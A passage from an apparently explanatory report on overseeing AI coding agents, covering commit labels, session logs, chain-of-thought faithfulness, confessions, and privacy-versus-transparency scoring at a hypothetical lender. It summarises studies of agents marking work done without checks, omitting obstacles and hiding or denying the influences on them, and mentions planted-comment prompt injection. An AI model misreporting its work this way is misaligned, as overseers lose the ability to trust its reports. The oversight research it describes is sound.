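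Since a revision in September 2026, OpenInfra has preferred the `Assisted-By` label. Contributors must also explain how much of the change came from the tool, and a separate `Signed-Off-By` line names the person responsible for the change. Reviewers are not allowed to reject a change because of its label, which removes one reason to hide the AI's contribution.

A gate can easily block a commit that an agent's own account submits without a label. It can't conclude that an unlabelled commit is human work, for several reasons:

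- Some tools add no label. OpenAI's Codex doesn't sign its commits, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026).
- Users can remove labels. Claude Code lets them replace the text, and Cursor lets them turn it off.
- Some projects forbid labels. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular repositories on GitHub. Among those that give agents rules for commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting the AI, and only 59 repositories require it. (A model classified the rules, so the figures are approximate.) For pull-request descriptions the balance is reversed, with 5.8% requiring disclosure and 1.9% prohibiting it.
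- A label can disappear legitimately. OpenInfra suggests that reviewers consider removing it if people have substantially reworked the change.

Contributors also ignore requests to disclose AI use. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of the year's pull requests included a disclosure. Given how widely programmers use AI, the true share of pull requests involving AI is probably much higher.

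Software can't reliably identify agents' commits when they are unsigned. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained detectors to find the agents' work. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words and a person's had 10, so an instruction to write short messages would remove much of the signal. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that rate only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were known agent work. Some of the rest may also have been agents' work, because the researchers had to count every unsigned commit as human. They conclude that tools should record authorship when they make the commit. At Bashi AI, agents acted through the technical lead's account, so even a careful reader of GitHub's records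 could not have determined authorship.

The position of a label also matters. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission says machine-readable marks are not enough on their own if people can't see them at the point of interaction. A reviewer who reads only the pull-request page may never open the commit message. The company should therefore put the disclosure in both places, as the FreeCAD project asks its contributors to do, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

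Even if the label is prominent and accurate, the second engineer can learn from it only that an agent worked on the change. She has to read the code to find out where the email addresses will go.

### What a detailed record can show

A log is more useful when someone can compare it with what the agent claims to have done. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, made this comparison for 45 working sessions of GitHub's Copilot agent, all from Khan's computer at Intel between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

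For each of these episodes, a program looked for any check after the last successful edit, such as a compiler run, a test, a run of the changed script or a look at the page in a browser. If it found none, it marked the episode as unverified. The first version marked 42.1% of episodes this way. Khan then inspected a random sample and found that the program had missed real checks, including test scripts with odd names. After three revisions, the figure was 25.1%.

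To correct for the remaining errors, Khan audited 30 episodes with each label, without the program's verdict in view. The "unverified" label was right in 25 and the "verified" label in 29. The corrected estimate therefore adds the true alarms to the cases that the program missed:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About one in four code-changing episodes ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). The agent's to-do list was even less reliable. Of the 322 items the agent marked as completed after making edits, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

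These numbers come from one developer and one product, and the developer audited his own sessions. Khan may also have tested some of the changes by hand, which the log would not show. But the program counted a check even if it failed, so the share of episodes without a *successful* check could be higher. The study is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size elsewhere. It also shows that a log can be useful at a gate, where a program can refuse the status "done" until the log contains a passing check that is newer than the last edit.

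Khan and Kumar K S argue that a record should let someone answer four questions about any change, at any later time:

- **Accountability:** Which agent, session and model produced this version, and on whose instruction?
- **Assurance:** What independent evidence shows that the change works, and is that evidence newer than the change?
- **Auditability:** Can anyone show that the record is complete and unaltered, and replay the decision?
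- **Containment:** Did sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

Their prototype stores events in a chain of digital fingerprints, like the log in Salfeld-Nebgen's hub. When they altered one entry, the verification detected the change. Five months of activity took up only 15 MB, so storage space is a poor reason not to keep such a record. But the chain can only reveal changes to recorded events, not events that were never recorded. A log can also mislead if it records edit requests without their results. Of the agent's 3,548 edit requests, 40 never succeeded, but a log of requests alone would show them as real changes.

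The prototype is small partly because it leaves out prompts, commands and file contents, which often include passwords. An auditor could see that the lending company's agent edited the error-handling file, but not what the engineer had asked for. A company deciding how much to keep has to weigh transparency against privacy.

In the lending case, even a perfect log of the agent's session would be misleading about containment. It would record no leak, because the email addresses go out only after deployment.

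### Where the trace stops

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes this problem for code repositories in general. A coding agent usually leaves an excellent trace of its edits, commands and tests, but the trace typically ends at the merge. It therefore misses later effects, such as other software acting on the change or users copying a public release. It can also miss effects from before the merge, such as a test run contacting an outside service.

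One group of researchers proposes following each important action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation (a way for someone to challenge the action and have it reviewed). They then examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and recorded which stages each one clearly described.

| Function | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
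|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A checkpoint before the consequential step | 6 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 |

The counts come from one person's coding of what documents describe, so they don't show that deployed systems lack these controls. Complaints, for instance, are largely outside the scope of a paper about an agent's performance. The pattern does support a narrower concern that organisations may improve the part they already do well. For example, adding more detail to the lending company's trace would not add a stage after the merge.

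The company could extend the trace by giving the change an identifier and including it in every error report the new code sends. If someone later finds email addresses at the log firm, they can use the identifier to trace them back to the pull request, the approval and the engineer's original instruction. The company can also search for the identifier to find every customer whose data the change sent.

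### How far to trust stated reasons

An agent can state its reasons in the text it writes while working, called a chain of thought, or in a summary afterwards. In both cases, a stated reason can be true of the code without being why the agent acted. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what caused the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, the model must have used it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers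 that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them almost every time, but in five of the six test settings it mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then the same question with the places swapped. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini systematically contradicted itself this way on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on only 0.04%.

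The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the studies calculated their rates over different sets of cases. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where a known influence had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all the question pairs, and most ordinary questions contain nothing that would push a model towards a contradiction. A company that wants to know how often stated reasons mislead overall would prefer the kind of figure Arcuschin and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues' figure is more relevant to cases where something improper did influence the agent.

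Whether a model's written reasoning reveals an influence also depends on how hard the influence is to use. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that took several steps of reasoning to use, and the models almost always showed that they had used them. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, which an agent has to work out in writing. It helps less with simple influences, such as a code comment claiming that the security team has already approved a file, because an agent can act on the comment without writing anything down.

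Asking an agent about its reasoning isn't enough to make its action transparent, because its answer can be false. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, found that models sometimes denied using a hint when asked, even though their answers showed that they had used it.

All these experiments used quiz questions, and most of the models tested are now old, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate for a coding agent of late 2026. The studies do show that a fluent, relevant reason can leave out the factor that changed the model's answer.

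### Whether agents report their problems

A reviewer often cares more about whether an agent admits what went wrong than about its motives. Developers can train models to make such admissions. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a model write a separate report after each answer, listing any instructions it had broken. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so an admission did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations that went unreported was higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those with no violation.

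Newer models don't necessarily report their work more fully. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. A company that runs the same models in its own software would have to write similar instructions itself.

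An omission of this kind is fairly easy to catch with a good log. If the agent tried to open a file and failed, the log includes the failed call. A program can list the failed calls and have a model judge check whether the summary accounts for each one. Some stated reasons can also be checked against the evidence. The lending company's agent may say it removed the column because no code in the repository reads it. A search can confirm that no code reads the column, even if the agent removed it for a different reason.

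### The case for imperfect records

Logs and labels are still useful despite these limits. Investigators rarely have a complete record, but a partial one can help them rule out explanations and work out whom to ask. Bashi's study relied on GitHub's records and saved transcripts, both of which had gaps. Khan and Kumar K S could find unverified work only because Copilot had stored its sessions. Even an unfaithful stated reason can be useful, because an investigator can later compare it with what the agent did.

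Like approvals, records help to establish who must answer for a change. A company has to start recording before anything goes wrong, because it can't reconstruct events that nobody recorded. These are good reasons to require a trace before every merge.

Logs, labels and stated reasons are not enough to make an action transparent to everyone, because a company can hold a perfect trace of the action that no affected person will ever see. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace from accountability evidence, which connects an action to someone who can question it and order a repair.

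### What the customer could find out

Suppose the lending company's change has been live for three months when a customer learns that the log firm has her email address. Suppose also that the company kept a full record of what the agent did and gives it to her.

| Her question | What the agent's full log would tell her |
|---|---|
| Did the company send my address, and when? | Nothing. The transfers happened after the agent had finished, so the answer is in the application's own records, if the company kept them |
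| Who received it? | The outside firm named in the code, but nobody to whom that firm passed it on |
| Who let this happen? | Which engineer asked for the change and which account approved it, but not whether the approver noticed the email field |
| Why did the error reports include my address? | The agent's stated reason, if it gave one, which may not be the real cause |
| Has anyone read or copied it? | Nothing. Only the log firm could know |
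| Can I have it deleted, and whom do I ask? | Nothing |

The log would also be thousands of lines long and contain details of the company's systems that the company could not safely release. A one-page notice would serve her better, and it would not need the agent's reasons. It could state what data went where and between which dates, what the company has asked the log firm to delete, whom she can contact, and what reference number to use.

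She might never receive such a notice unless she asks. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't help her, because she never dealt with the agent. Under the GDPR, she can ask the company what data it holds about her and who has received it, but she has to suspect something first. If the transfer counts as a personal-data breach that is likely to put her at high risk, the company generally has to tell her. The data-protection officer has to judge whether an email address in an error report reaches that level, because the gate can't.

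### Testing whether reasons deserve weight in a score

Some companies will want to score an action higher when the agent explains it well, and experiments on real coding tasks could show whether they should.

Researchers could test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts it cites. If the agent says it removed a database column because no code reads it, they would add code that reads it and run the task again. If the stated reason was the real one, the agent should now keep the column. They would also add influences that a careful agent should ignore or report, such as a false comment that the database team has approved the removal, and count how often the agent changes its action without mentioning the comment. They would need to run each version many times.

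A score also has to predict violations, and faithful reasons might not help with that. To test this, two groups of judges, human or model, would assess the same changes using the code and the trace, but only one group would also see the agent's reasons. Later investigation would establish which changes were violations. If the judges who saw the reasons had fewer false passes and no more false alarms, the score should give the reasons some weight. If they had more false passes, the reasons would be leading judges to accept bad changes, and the company should hide them until the judge has given a verdict.

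The researchers would then need to repeat the test with agents that had learned what earns a good score. Chen and colleagues' reward experiment shows how much a model's stated reasons can differ from its behaviour when training rewards only the outcome. Rewarding explanations could teach an agent to write more convincing ones, which is easier than acting better.

Until someone runs such tests on current agents, the safest rule is to let an agent's stated reasons count against an action but never for it. If the agent admits that a test failed, the merge should stop, but a good explanation should not make up for a missing approval. However, if developers train the agent on the gate's decisions, this rule penalizes honest admissions, and the agent may learn to stop making them. Joglekar and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding confessions separately, and a company that trains its own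 agents should do the same.

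## How criteria conflict and whether scores can settle it

When a company judges each action on several criteria, doing better on one sometimes means doing worse on another. Engineers can remove some of these conflicts by changing what a log contains, who can read it, or when a person has to approve an action. For the rest, someone has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another.

### Full logs against privacy

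Suppose the lending company's agent investigates why one loan application failed. It opens the applicant's record, reruns the application and finds the fault. A full log of this work would contain her name, income and debts, even if the fault had nothing to do with her.

The argument for logging everything is that nobody knows in advance what an investigator will need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold personal data and details of access credentials, making it a valuable target for attackers. Logging can itself break privacy law. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded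 an organisation in 2022 for logging too much about people's requests to have their data erased. The paper recommends keeping erased data out of logs, recording only what is essential and setting a date for deleting old entries.

Erasure is especially awkward for a log that links its entries with digital fingerprints, because deleting one entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep most personal data out of the log from the start. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a system that does this field by field. When an agent wants to send an email, the system treats its parts differently:

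| Part of the email | Why a rule might need it | What leaves the agent's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attachments | To limit attachments | The number |
| Recipient's address | To stop emails to other companies | Only the domain, such as "example.com" |
| Subject and body | No rule uses them | Nothing |

Before removing anything, the software computes a fingerprint of the complete email and stores it in the log. An auditor who later obtains the email can check whether it is the one the agent proposed to send. The company can also change which fields it discloses without invalidating old entries.

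The software on the agent's side computes the fingerprint, so a compromised agent environment could supply a false one. An auditor who has no copy of the email can't reconstruct it from the fingerprint. And if an action has only a few possible contents, anyone with the log can try them all until one matches. Oswal also reports that an early version of one filter kept the identifier it was supposed to remove.

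Another solution is to encrypt the personal data and later make it unreadable. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system in which erasing a person's data clears the encrypted contents but leaves the rows in place, so the chain stays intact. For systems that erase data by destroying keys, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explains that deleting the key for a single event isn't enough if the software can compute it again from a master key. The paper says that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

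Kaptein and colleagues suggest a simpler split. Auditors would get broad access to a permanent record of which rules ran and the results. The contents of each step would sit in a separate store that people could open only to investigate an incident.

These designs remove most of the conflict in the failed application, since an auditor rarely needs the applicant's income to see what the agent did. They help less if the applicant complains that the agent treated her unfairly. An investigator would then need her details and those of comparable applicants, but a design that protects privacy removes those data or deletes them early.

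The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so the minimum doesn't always determine how long they are kept. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, banks and similar institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires. The six-month rule has been postponed and doesn't yet bind the lending company, even for its scoring model.

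Once it does, the company could probably refuse to erase log entries that the law requires it to keep, because the GDPR makes an exception for data needed to meet a legal obligation. But it couldn't use that exception for the coding agent's logs, because it keeps those under its own policy, which doesn't create a legal obligation.

### Approval against speed

At two in the morning, an alarm shows that the new error reports are sending customers' email addresses to the log firm. The agent proposes to switch the reports off. The engineer who has to approve this is asleep, and every hour of waiting exposes more customers.

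Article 14 asks for proportionate human oversight, not approval of every action. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it describes a "paradox" in which the law demands human oversight of systems meant to act independently. Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose, which fits the evidence that reviewers catch less as requests pile up.

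The AI Act contains a model for urgent cases. When police use a high-risk system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. This requirement doesn't apply to the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. The lending company could similarly let the agent switch off a faulty feature at once, provided a person reviews the decision the next morning and can switch the feature back on.

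Approval afterwards works only if the action can still be undone when approval is refused. Switching off error reports meets this condition, since the company can switch them back on and lose only a few reports. Asking the log firm to delete everything it received doesn't, because the company may need those records to work out which customers to notify. When an action is both urgent and irreversible, acting quickly conflicts with getting approval first, and the company has to pay someone to be on call or accept the delay.

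### Disclosure against security

Suppose the agent discovers that anyone can read other people's loan applications by changing a number in a web address. To be transparent, the agent would explain in its pull request what the flaw is and how the new code fixes it. But if contractors or the public can read the repository, an attacker could use that explanation to exploit the flaw until the fix is live.

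Restricted access solves most of this. The company can show the full description to the engineers who need it, and publish it after deployment. Legislators chose a similar arrangement for the police searches. Police must document each use and show the file to supervisory authorities on request, but may leave out sensitive operational data.

The checks on an agent raise the same problem. In Kodathala's system, the agent can't read the policy that governs it, so someone who manipulates the agent can't use it to look for gaps. Administrators can still read the policy and export the audit records, so the system stays transparent to the people who need it to be. But an agent that is told why a gate refused its action can often correct the mistake, as the airline tests showed, even though each reason also reveals something about the rules. A company can give full reasons for ordinary errors, such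 as a missing test, and shorter ones for possible attacks.

Design can't remove the conflict over when to disclose a flaw. Customers may need to know quickly that others could read their applications, even if the company would prefer to finish the repair first. This problem is harder for open-source projects, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is before every user has installed the fix.

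### Readable reasoning against capability

When an agent plans to remove a database column, a reviewer may want to read how it reached the plan. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed forms that people can't read. Training for better performance can unintentionally push a model towards these forms. The report cites the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after being optimised for performance.

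Requiring a readable justification alongside each action doesn't remove the conflict, since the reasons an agent states may not be the real ones. The conflict remains for anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning to detect deception, and Reid and colleagues consider that reasoning the best tool now available for doing so.

This conflict matters less for a gate that relies on outside evidence. The database team can confirm that a backup exists regardless of how the agent reasoned. The lending company can't settle the conflict one action at a time, because the developer settled it when training the model. The company can only choose between models, or limit one whose reasoning is harder to read to tasks where outside checks are strong.

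### Conflicts that legislators have already ranked

A company isn't free to weigh every criterion as it likes. For example, under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in July, the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two articles, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company therefore can't defend an unlawful transfer of personal data by saying that the transfer made a system more transparent under the AI Act.

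One of the two exceptions, Article 4a, concerns a conflict between fairness and privacy. To find out whether a system discriminates by ethnicity, for example, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The July amendments extend the legal basis for certain processing of this kind, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. (The other exception, Article 59, covers supervised testing programmes.)

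This could matter if the old column in the lending company's database holds sensitive data that the compliance department uses for its bias check. Privacy would then be a reason to delete the column, and fairness a reason to keep it. The amended law may permit the company to keep using the data, but only under the article's conditions. The law would not help if nobody used the data.

Legislators have ranked only some duties, mostly in general terms. They haven't said how much detail an agent's log should contain when more detail helps investigators but exposes customers' information. Companies have to decide this themselves, and they may want to use scores to do so.

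### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose a panel at the lending company uses a scale from 0 to 1 to score two ways of logging the agent's work. Full logging gets 0.9 for transparency, 0.2 for privacy and 0.8 for oversight. Redacted logging gets 0.6 for transparency, 0.8 for privacy and 0.6 for oversight. Redaction lowers the oversight score because reviewers see less of what the agent was working on.

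The company could combine these scores in several ways, and they don't all favour the same option.

| Rule | Result | What it assumes about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Redacted, 0.67 to 0.63 | A gain on one criterion makes up for an equal loss on another, however low the other already is |
| Weighted sum, transparency counted twice | Full, 0.70 to 0.65 | A gain of 0.1 in transparency makes up for a loss of 0.2 in privacy |
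| Minimum: compare each option's lowest score | Redacted, 0.6 to 0.2 | Nothing makes up for a worse lowest score |
| Threshold: reject anything below 0.3 on privacy | Redacted, because full logging is out | Nothing makes up for privacy below 0.3; above that, the rule is silent |
| Strict priority, privacy first | Redacted | No gain elsewhere justifies even a tiny loss of privacy |
| Strict priority, transparency first | Full | No gain elsewhere justifies even a tiny loss of transparency |
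| No combination: show all three scores | Neither wins; full logging leads on two criteria and redacted on one | Whoever reads the scores decides |

With a weighted sum, a fairly small disagreement about the weights can change the choice. If privacy and oversight share the remaining weight equally, full logging scores highest whenever transparency has more than 40% of the total. Transparency gets 33% if all three criteria count equally, and 50% if it counts twice as much as each of the others. Reasonable people could defend either weighting, so the result depends mostly on who chooses the weights.

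Using the minimum score avoids weights but ignores every score except the lowest. Full logging would still have a minimum of 0.2 even if the panel raised its transparency and oversight scores to a perfect 1.0, so it would tie with an option that scored 0.2 on all three criteria.

A threshold ignores less, because the company can still compare the options that pass, but it creates a sharp edge. An option with 0.29 for privacy fails and one with 0.31 passes, although the panel could hardly tell them apart. (The violation score that Kaptein and colleagues compute is a hybrid, since low scores add up but a single score of 1 decides the result.)

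Strict priority is appropriate when one duty overrides another, as the GDPR often overrides a company's own logging policy. It is too rigid for most other choices, since a difference of 0.01 on the first criterion makes the others irrelevant. A company also has to be careful about what it ranks. Kodathala's system ranks policies by where they apply, so a policy for a particular user overrides one for the whole workspace, which overrides a cautious default. This makes exceptions easy to write, but a careless exception can weaken a protection that everyone else assumes is in force.

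Showing the uncombined scores lets the company discard any option that is worse than another on every criterion, without choosing weights. It also shows where a better option would have to improve, and looking for one is often a better use of the panel's time than arguing about weights. For example, the company could give most people the redacted log and keep the full contents encrypted for 30 days, accessible only to investigators. If the panel scored this at 0.8 for transparency, 0.7 for privacy and 0.8 for oversight, it would beat both original options under either weighted sum (0.77 with equal weights) and under the minimum. Only strict priority would still choose one of the originals.

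### Whether the scores can be added at all

Adding scores makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. A panel that gives full logging 0.2 for privacy and redacted logging 0.8 may mean only that redaction is better, in which case it could just as well have given them 0.4 and 0.8. But with 0.4 for privacy, full logging would win under equal weights, by 0.70 to 0.67, even though the panel would still rank the options the same way on every criterion.

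Ordinal scores show only the order of the options, and some rules need more than that. Strict priority works with ordinal scores because it only compares options on one criterion at a time. Taking the minimum works only if a score of 0.6 for transparency means the same as 0.6 for privacy, which is a strong assumption about two different things. A threshold requires one point on the scale to have a fixed meaning. In the example, changing 0.2 to 0.4 would also lift full logging over the privacy floor of 0.3. It would be better for the company to define the floor as a checkable fact, such as "no customer's financial details remain readable in the log after 30 days".

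In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score countries' AI policies from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified one). They state that the numbers "do not establish equal intervals between adjacent anchors", but still average them, with precautions. All five categories have equal weight by default. Anyone who uses other weights must declare and justify them before scoring, and must also report the default result. The framework also reports each category separately, because a high total can hide a weak category.

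These precautions make the total harder to manipulate, but they don't make the intervals equal. Prabhakar and colleagues describe their numbers as an aid to comparison and diagnosis, where an imprecise average does limited harm. If the scores were used to approve or block a deployment, the same imprecision could determine the outcome.

Missing scores are another danger. Under the framework, an item that nobody can score drops out of the average, and the remaining items share its weight. This is fair to a country whose documents are hard to find. But if the lending company did the same when it couldn't assess the privacy of full logging, that option's score would rise from 0.63 to 0.85, and the least-understood option would score highest. The framework gives no overall score when a whole category is missing. A gate should be at least as strict and stop the action until someone has assessed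 the missing criterion.

### A scheme that combines vetoes and weights

No published scheme among those discussed here has shown that weighted scores lead to better decisions about individual agent actions. The closest example for software teams scores the models behind the agents. Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026), in *Operationalizing Regulations into Code*, propose a method for choosing a language model for software work. A model must first meet five conditions, and failing any one of them disqualifies it:

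- public technical documentation
- human oversight enabled
- resistance to prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads)
- no retraining on users' inputs
- control over where data goes, as Brazilian data-protection law requires.

The method then scores each model from 1 to 5 on five pillars. The total is twice the weighted average, so the highest possible score is 10.

| Pillar | Weight | Model A, in the cloud | Model B, on the company's own machines |
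|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | 25% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | 25% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Data management | 20% | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Transparency and explainability | 15% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Operational maturity | 15% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| **Total out of 10** | | **8.72** | **7.13** |

Both models are disqualified despite these totals. Model A processes data in Europe without explicit assurance that this is suitable for Brazilians' data. Model B followed a planted instruction in one of the 20 test scenarios, and its documentation was incomplete.

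The pilot shows why a veto can be useful. Model A's total of 8.72 gives no sign that using the model might be illegal for a Brazilian company. A model could also score very poorly on a criterion that has no veto and still outrank another model. If Model A's transparency score fell from 4.6 to 1, the lowest possible, its total would drop only to 7.64, which is still higher than Model B's.

The vetoes in this example rule out both candidates, so a company has to find a third model, add controls that fix the failures, or relax a condition. Relaxing the condition on data location would mean accepting a legal risk, and the company should record that as a decision rather than hide it in a revised score. The prompt-injection veto is based on a single scenario, so a model could pass or fail by luck.

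The choice of weights matters less here than in the logging example. Model B would overtake Model A only if data management made up about 45% of the total weight and the other pillars kept their proportions. But Quintino and colleagues set the weights themselves, based on how often each kind of obligation appears in the rules and how severe the penalties are, and experts have yet to validate them. Two people rated the answers, but the researchers didn't keep their separate ratings, so nobody can check how closely they agreed.

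### A scheme that takes the lowest score

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, use the minimum for a reason that applies to much more than their study. They tested whether the NIST framework leads to useful action at a simulated consumer lender. GPT-5.5 played four roles, from senior executive to the owner of a single system, and responded to problems such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. The lender used either a conventional scoring model or a language-model assistant for its loan staff. A language model scored all 120 responses.

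One measure assessed whether work under the framework would reach other parts of the organisation. It had four parts, each scored from 0 to 2: whether the role could turn the framework into practical work, the response made clear who was responsible, the result would be useful at other levels, and the result reached someone with the authority to act. The overall score was the lowest of the four. Simons and Broniatowski treat the parts as a chain, so good local work "could not compensate" for a missing link to authority.

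Scoring each response by its lowest part score instead of its average made a large difference. Only 57 of the 120 responses got full marks this way. All 120 got full marks on the first two parts, so averaging would have given every response at least 1 out of 2, including any that reached nobody with authority.

The researchers also measured how well the framework fitted the system, by averaging the scores for three parts with equal weights. In their main results, however, they counted the fit as full only if the average was 2, the maximum. This required every part to score 2, so a lower score on any part was in effect another veto. A company that sees "average score" in a compliance scheme should check how the scheme uses the average.

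The study used simulated staff and an automated scorer, so it doesn't show how real lenders behave. It also scored responses to governance problems rather than agents' actions. Its argument for using the minimum score depends on how the task is structured. When an agent deletes a column, approval, a backup and a way to restore the data form a chain, because a perfect approval is no use if the backup doesn't work. Transparency and privacy don't form such a chain, since a log can be very private and still moderately useful.

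### For and against a single number

Supporters of weighted scores can argue that refusing to use weights doesn't avoid the trade-off. An engineer who chooses full logging has decided that its benefits outweigh the loss of privacy, whether or not she writes this down. If the weights are declared, the data-protection officer can see that transparency has half the weight, object, and show that the choice would change at 40%. Declared weights also make decisions more consistent across similar cases, whereas two reviewers with the same three scores might decide differently without them.

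This is a good argument for declaring the weights, but a weaker one for reporting only the total. A manager who sees 0.70 against 0.65 can't tell that the better-scoring option would store applicants' incomes in a log that many people can read. The total looks like a measurement, but it depends partly on a judgement about how much customers' privacy is worth. Two options can also have the same total for very different reasons, as OpenInfra's and matplotlib's AI policies did when each scored 18 points.

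An agent or a team that knows the formula can exploit it too. Under equal weights, raising transparency by 0.3 makes up for lowering privacy by 0.3. People under pressure to reach a passing score will write a more detailed log if that is easier than removing personal data.

Scores are therefore best used in a limited way. Any option that breaches a legal duty or would cause serious, irreversible harm should be ruled out, whatever its total score. If an option passes this test but involves a real conflict between criteria, a person should see its separate scores. Weights can help rank the acceptable options in routine cases, where a wrong choice does little harm and someone can reverse it.

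To test whether a weighted sum of transparency and privacy scores is justified, a company could ask data-protection staff, engineers and customers to choose between many pairs of realistic logging designs. If one set of weights predicts their choices well, the weighted sum is a fair summary of what they value. If they refuse every gain in transparency once privacy falls below a certain point, the company needs to set a minimum level of privacy. If each group chooses consistently but the groups' choices fit very different weights, better scoring won't help, because the groups disagree about values and someone needs the authority to decide between them.

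### Who may set the weights

In Simons and Broniatowski's simulation, all 30 responses from senior executives got full marks for carrying the work through the organisation, compared with 3 of 30 from system owners. The researchers don't conclude that the executives reasoned better. Executives can decide how much risk the company accepts, pay for a correction or stop a system. The people who run the system are more likely to notice a problem first, but often lack the power to act on it.

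The work of scoring can be divided the same way. Engineers and privacy staff should supply and explain the scores because they know what each logging option would store. Senior managers should approve the weights because the weights express how much risk the company is willing to impose on its customers, and those managers can be held accountable for that decision. The team whose change is waiting for approval should not set the scores or the weights, and the agent should not have access to the file that contains them.

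The weights also have to be set before anyone scores a particular change. Otherwise a manager who wants full logging can raise the weight of transparency to just over 40% and present the result as an output of the method. Prabhakar and colleagues' rule of reporting the default result next to the custom one would expose this adjustment.

Managers may choose how to weigh transparency against privacy when comparing lawful options, but they can't let other criteria outweigh a legal duty. Their interests also differ from those of the customers whose data is in the log, who usually don't know the company is making this choice. The company can take customers' interests into account by asking a customer panel or consumer organisation to comment on the privacy floor, and by requiring the data-protection officer's written advice before anyone lowers it.
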